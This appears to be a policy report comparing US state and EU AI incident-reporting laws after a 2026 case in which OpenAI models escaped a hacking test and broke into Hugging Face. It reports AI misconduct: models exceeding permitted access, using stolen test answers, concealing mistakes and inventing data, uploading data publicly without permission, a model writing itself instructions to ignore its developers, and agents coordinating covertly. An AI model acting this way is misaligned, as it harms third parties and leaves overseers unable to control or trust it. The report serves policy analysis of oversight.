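The executive branch did more in the autumn. The Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, first met in October. It commissioned a report on AI's risks, including the risk of losing control of models, and asked an official to set up a way to report incidents. Both tasks fit the problems that the breach exposed. In early December the group gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).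 This may prove to be the most important federal measure to follow the breach, but a president can abandon it much more easily than a law.

Companies also tried to influence the content of any new law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill among lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would end the pressure for anything stronger. Any group with a prepared proposal can use a policy window, including the companies that a law would regulate.

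It is too early to know whether a new rule reduced the harm, but the three bills under consideration on December 4 can be compared with what went wrong in July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who would test models** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
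| **Main control** | Binding safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | Audits, without binding federal safety standards |
| **Sponsors** | Two Democrats and one Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat; the Republican co-author of the first version has not signed on |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses the problem most directly. It would require evaluators to test models before a company deploys them, even internally, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That would answer Hawley's question about liability and could give a company in Hugging Face's position a clear claim to compensation.

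The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a model's release, which would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. OpenAI said the more capable of its two models was an internal prototype it never intended to release, so a release licence alone would not have covered that model when it broke into Hugging Face.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in its first week in January 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until the middle of 2028, two years after the breach.

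## AI incident reporting laws and what they bring to light

OpenAI announced the July 2026 breach voluntarily, although California already had a law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Most of these duties apply only after someone has been seriously harmed, and the reports go to officials rather than the public, so a silent failure can remain unknown to the public even where reporting is mandatory.

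### Who must report what

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer generally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the law has the same weakness as breach notification laws, which is that an incident nobody discovers never has to be reported.

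New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law to require such reports. All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, and a report needs little more than a date and a brief summary (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

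The EU's duties depend on a different term, "serious incident". The AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The duty began in August 2025, and the office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Article 55 sets no specific deadline, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign it promise to report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days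 of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess who is eligible for public benefits. It was due to start in August 2026, but it can have little effect until the other rules on high-risk systems apply, and the Commission has proposed to postpone those rules.

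| Law | Deadline | Who gets the report | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Yearly reports by that office |
| EU, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing as a matter of course |
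| EU, Article 73 | Normally 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread harm | The national authority that supervises the product | Nothing as a matter of course |

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers who write on AI policy, found that the July breach may not fit any of them.

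1. **Somebody steals or tampers with a model and a person is hurt.** This covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. But the developer must report it only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of a frontier model and used them quietly, the theft would not count.
2. **A catastrophic risk comes true.** The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The July breach came nowhere near this, and an incident that did would seldom need a law to bring it to the government's attention.
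3. **The developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt.** OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody was injured.
4. **A model deceives its developer.** This is the only kind that requires no actual harm. The model must use deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

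Only the fourth kind could fit the July breach, and every part of it is debatable. The models got around restrictions and used stolen answers in a test, which looks deceptive, but they may have just used every available means to complete the task without trying to hide anything. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the breach probably meets that condition. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused little damage and was far from mass injury.

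An AI model found an unknown software flaw and broke into a company without instructions, but California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One could argue that such a hack is good evidence of a growing risk of catastrophic cyberattacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

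SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, which describes the July breach much better than SB 53 does. But it also required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have had much the same argument about it. Of the two bills, Newsom was willing to sign only SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena object mainly to the order of events that the definition assumes. A developer has to judge whether a model was deceptive, and whether catastrophe has become more likely, before it knows whether it must report, but officials need the report to help them answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would rather base reporting on how much an incident is likely to change what the government or public believes about the risks. A surprising result, a sign of advanced hacking or biological skill, or a security failure could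 then be enough to require a report, even if nobody was hurt.

They also want officials to be able to demand details, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice and whether anything similar had happened before. The last question was relevant because OpenAI had not yet disclosed the German website incident of May. The state laws would not have required OpenAI to answer it even if the July breach had been reportable.

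### Three invented failures

Three hypothetical cases show how differently the laws treat silent failures. In the first, an office assistant built on a frontier model leaks customers' records to an outsider, and nobody notices. In the second, a model that assesses benefit claims wrongly rejects claims from one ethnic group more often than those from others. In the third, a frontier model escapes its test environment, browses the internet and is shut down before it hurts anyone.

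| | Leaking assistant | Biased benefits model | Escaped model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable only if it deceived its developer and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| **EU, Article 55** | Perhaps, once somebody finds the leak | Not reportable, unless one of the most capable models is behind it | Probably not reportable |
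| **EU, Article 73** | Not normally reportable | Reportable, once the rules apply and the provider knows | Not reportable |

The state laws would not cover the leaking assistant because nobody is injured and the model has not tried to deceive its developer. In the EU, data protection is a fundamental right, so the leak could be a serious incident under Article 55. But the model's provider may not run the assistant and might never hear of the leak. No reporting law has any effect until someone discovers the leak. If the company that runs the assistant did discover it, ordinary breach laws would apply in both places, so the AI laws would add little.

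The benefits model scores claims, so it is unlikely to be a frontier model covered by the state laws, but Article 73 fits it quite well. Unlawful discrimination breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the provider would have 15 days to report it. However, the provider would have to recognise the discrimination first. The Dutch tax authority knew that its risk model used nationality and did not think this was wrong, so it probably would not have filed a report even if Article 73 had applied in 2014.

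In the case of the escaped model, whether Article 55 applies depends largely on luck. The escape might be almost identical to the one in July, but if no company is hacked, there is no obvious harm to property or rights for the article to cover. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

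The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the act never mentions near misses, while the code mentions them three times. For example, a company that signs the code must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. This requires the company to track near misses internally, but not to report them.

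### From detection to publication

An incident has to get through four steps before the public can learn of it from an official report. Somebody at the company must detect it. The company must recognise it as a kind of incident that the law covers. It must then file a report, and finally somebody must publish an account that identifies what happened. The chance of all four is the product of the separate chances, where each one assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

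P(public) = P(detected) × P(recognised) × P(reported) × P(published)

The numbers below are invented to show how the multiplication works. Nobody knows the real ones.

| Step | Invented chance | Incidents left, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody at the company detects the incident | 40% | 400 |
| The company recognises it as reportable | 25% | 100 |
| The company files a report | 80% | 80 |
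| Somebody publishes an identifiable account | 10% | 8 |

None of the individual chances is absurdly low, yet the public hears of fewer than one incident in a hundred. Officials hear of 80.

Doubling the chance at any step doubles the final number, so the steps that start lowest have the most room for improvement. If heavy fines made every company file every report it owed, the public would learn of 10 incidents instead of 8. If the law covered more kinds of incident and recognition rose from 25 to 75 percent, the public would learn of 24 incidents and officials would learn of 240. This supports Arnold and Llerena's emphasis on the definition, at least if most companies already obey the law as they understand it.

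Detection may be worse than assumed in the table, since Anthropic did not find its own three escapes until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A wider definition would not get incidents like those reported unless the company also had to look for them.

The calculation leaves out all unofficial disclosures, including those from leaks, victims who speak up and outsiders who find traces on the internet. Some of the most important disclosures in 2026 came from these sources.

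### Databases and adverse-event reports

Researchers who rely on databases compiled from news stories also miss failures that no journalist has covered. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts were public, but no journalist had written about them, so such a database had nothing to record. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and published their report on September 4.

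A count based on publication dates would therefore have shown a burst of incidents at OpenAI in September 2026, although the models had misbehaved at various times over the previous year. In the public-health approach to AI incidents, analysts who mistake a burst of disclosures for an outbreak will put that type of incident in the wrong phase. It would help to record both when an incident happened and when it became known, but the company may be the only one that knows when it happened.

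The US Food and Drug Administration accepts reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, who do not have to prove that the drug was responsible. Analysts look for patterns across the reports that no single doctor could see. A similar system for AI could help catch the biased benefits model, because 300 similar complaints about the same software might prompt someone to check it. It would work less well for the leaking assistant, whose victims would not notice anything to complain about.

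People report only a fraction of drug side effects, and they report more after a drug has been in the news. The number of reports therefore doesn't measure how common a side effect is. Likewise, a count of AI complaints wouldn't measure how often a model errs.

Nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals all have incident reporting, and most writers on AI governance want something similar for AI, though they agree less about how it should work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals had different and sometimes conflicting designs and goals, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed which design suits which purpose. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses needs many reports, so it has reason to promise leniency. If it wants to hold companies responsible, it needs names and evidence, and companies will be more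 careful about what they tell it.

### OpenAI's six cases

The day after the Nightingale Collective's report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident, and promised a policy on such disclosures. It published the policy on September 16, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six more cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

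- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries it kept for its own later use, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the information it wanted, it made up earnings figures.
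- On two occasions, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board, where they exchanged requests and answers.
- A group of agents put a workbook on public hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

In two of these cases, the model moved data onto the public internet without permission, a form of data exfiltration in which no person stole the data. The two uploads in the fourth case date from October 2025 and January 2026, so the public learned of the first more than ten months later. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the six behaviours in the last six months. If that is accurate for the October upload, nobody at the company noticed it for more than four months.

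The state laws would probably not have brought any of the six cases to light. None involved a reported injury, so the first three kinds of critical safety incident do not apply. The model that generated instructions to itself to ignore its developers comes closest to the fourth kind, because it was undermining their control. But it would be hard to argue that 27 summaries materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

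### The rules OpenAI set for itself

OpenAI's new policy covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior leaders.

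As written, OpenAI's policy is stricter than SB 53. It covers incidents that harm nobody, its main deadlines are at most slightly longer than California's, and the public can read the result. But it has a large exception for complex cases, generally those that involve other companies, which go on a slower track with no fixed number of days. A repeat of the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly go on that track. OpenAI can also change the policy at any time, and the senior leaders who hear appeals have the most to lose from embarrassing news.

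Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* qualifies a similar statement OpenAI had made earlier that month. The company had signed the EU's code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI had not mentioned these rules, but it was right that a gap existed, because a dormant wiki full of posts by AI agents does not clearly belong in any of those categories.

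### What OpenAI told the EU

Accounts conflict over what OpenAI reported under the AI Act. On September 7, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered questions about the wiki and said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The next day, Hennis concluded that the report concerned the wiki and wondered why OpenAI had filed it when the wiki did not seem to meet the act's threshold.

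Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, instead states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not the wiki incident. Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI disclosed the July breach to the office. The most likely explanation is that Regnier was referring to the Hugging Face report and others assumed he meant the wiki incident. This confusion is a result of confidential reporting, because only OpenAI and the authorities can look up what the company filed.

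Euractiv's main story was about a third incident. Independent security researchers had revealed on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempts. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report.

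| Incident in 2026 | Who made it public | Formal report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiki takeover, May | Outside researchers, September | No, according to Euractiv |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, September | No, as the Commission confirmed |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, July | Yes |

OpenAI reported the incident that another company had already detected and made public, but not the two that had attracted no attention. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. The act's wording makes that interpretation defensible, but it also means that the reporting duty had the least effect on the incidents the public knew least about.

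The Commission may test that interpretation. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including whether their escaped models had affected organisations in the EU. Officially it was still only assessing their replies, but Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

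An investigation would have to address the act's exemption for research. Both companies' models escaped during tests, before anyone had released them for that use. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the act reaches that far. If it does not, the EU's duty would not cover incidents during internal research, and neither would a law that covers only released models.

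### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked the state to make the law stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it wanted developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins or access to confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

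A duty to monitor would help with undetected harm, which the reporting laws barely address. In the invented calculation, it would raise the first number and therefore every later one. The duty would also have applied to the July breach, because that happened during a test.

But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal. Its own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. One expert told *Fortune* that the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors may not be able to absorb such costs. This is a reason for California to decide for itself which companies the duty should cover, rather than adopt OpenAI's draft unchanged, but it is not a reason to reject monitoring.

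In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. Reports from developers are supposed to ease this dilemma by showing which risks are real. The guide concludes that California will need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents, and lists how officials sort that information among the important early choices.

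By this standard, the July breach exposed a serious fault in SB 53. The breach was probably the year's best evidence about what happens when developers test powerful models, but the law did not entitle the state to a report on it. The guide's advice may reach the right people, because one of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

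To limit the burden of wider reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a short notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a full report afterwards. Less urgent incidents could go into a periodic report, with details anonymised or combined. They also warn against making reporting depend on a risk assessment whose contents the law does not specify, because a company could then avoid reporting by doing a careless assessment.

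### Confidential or public reports

One argument for confidentiality is that it makes people more willing to report mistakes candidly. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing them. The aviation regulator normally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. People report errors to NASA that nobody would otherwise have discovered. The EU's code similarly tries to encourage companies to report by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

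Security is the other reason to keep some details of an incident confidential. A detailed public report on how a model escaped could help attackers, or perhaps help a later model escape. The researchers who found EchoLeak waited to publish until Microsoft had fixed it for a similar reason. A report that describes a developer's methods can also reveal trade secrets.

Public reports put pressure on companies that confidential reports do not. The pollution inventory led factories to promise to cut pollution partly because it named them publicly. Like the inventory, SB 53's summary will come out every year, but it will omit company names, which helped make the inventory newsworthy. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the summary may also have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

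Publicity also brings in outside expertise. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions about the July breach came from academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies, who could ask them because OpenAI had published an account. A state emergency office has a much narrower range of knowledge. If it does not understand why a confidential report matters, nobody else can point this out.

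Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new rule made every report public, and companies responded by looking less hard for incidents and arguing more about whether they must report them. Detection falls from 40 to 20 percent and reporting from 80 to 50 percent, while recognition stays at 25 percent. Out of 1,000 incidents, the public would then see 25 instead of 8, but officials would see 25 instead of 80. The rule would be an improvement only if public pressure on 25 incidents achieved more than officials would have achieved with 80.

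Aviation incident reporting is more public than reporting under SB 53, which weakens it as a precedent for confidential AI reports. NASA's scheme protects individual pilots from punishment, but it publishes what happened, and serious accidents still get a public investigation. SB 53 protects the company and also keeps the account of the incident from the public. A law could require immediate confidential notice, followed by a public account after a fixed delay long enough for the company to fix the flaw. OpenAI's policy shows that a developer can publish some incidents within days, although this is easier for a company that chooses which incidents to publish than for one that must publish them all.
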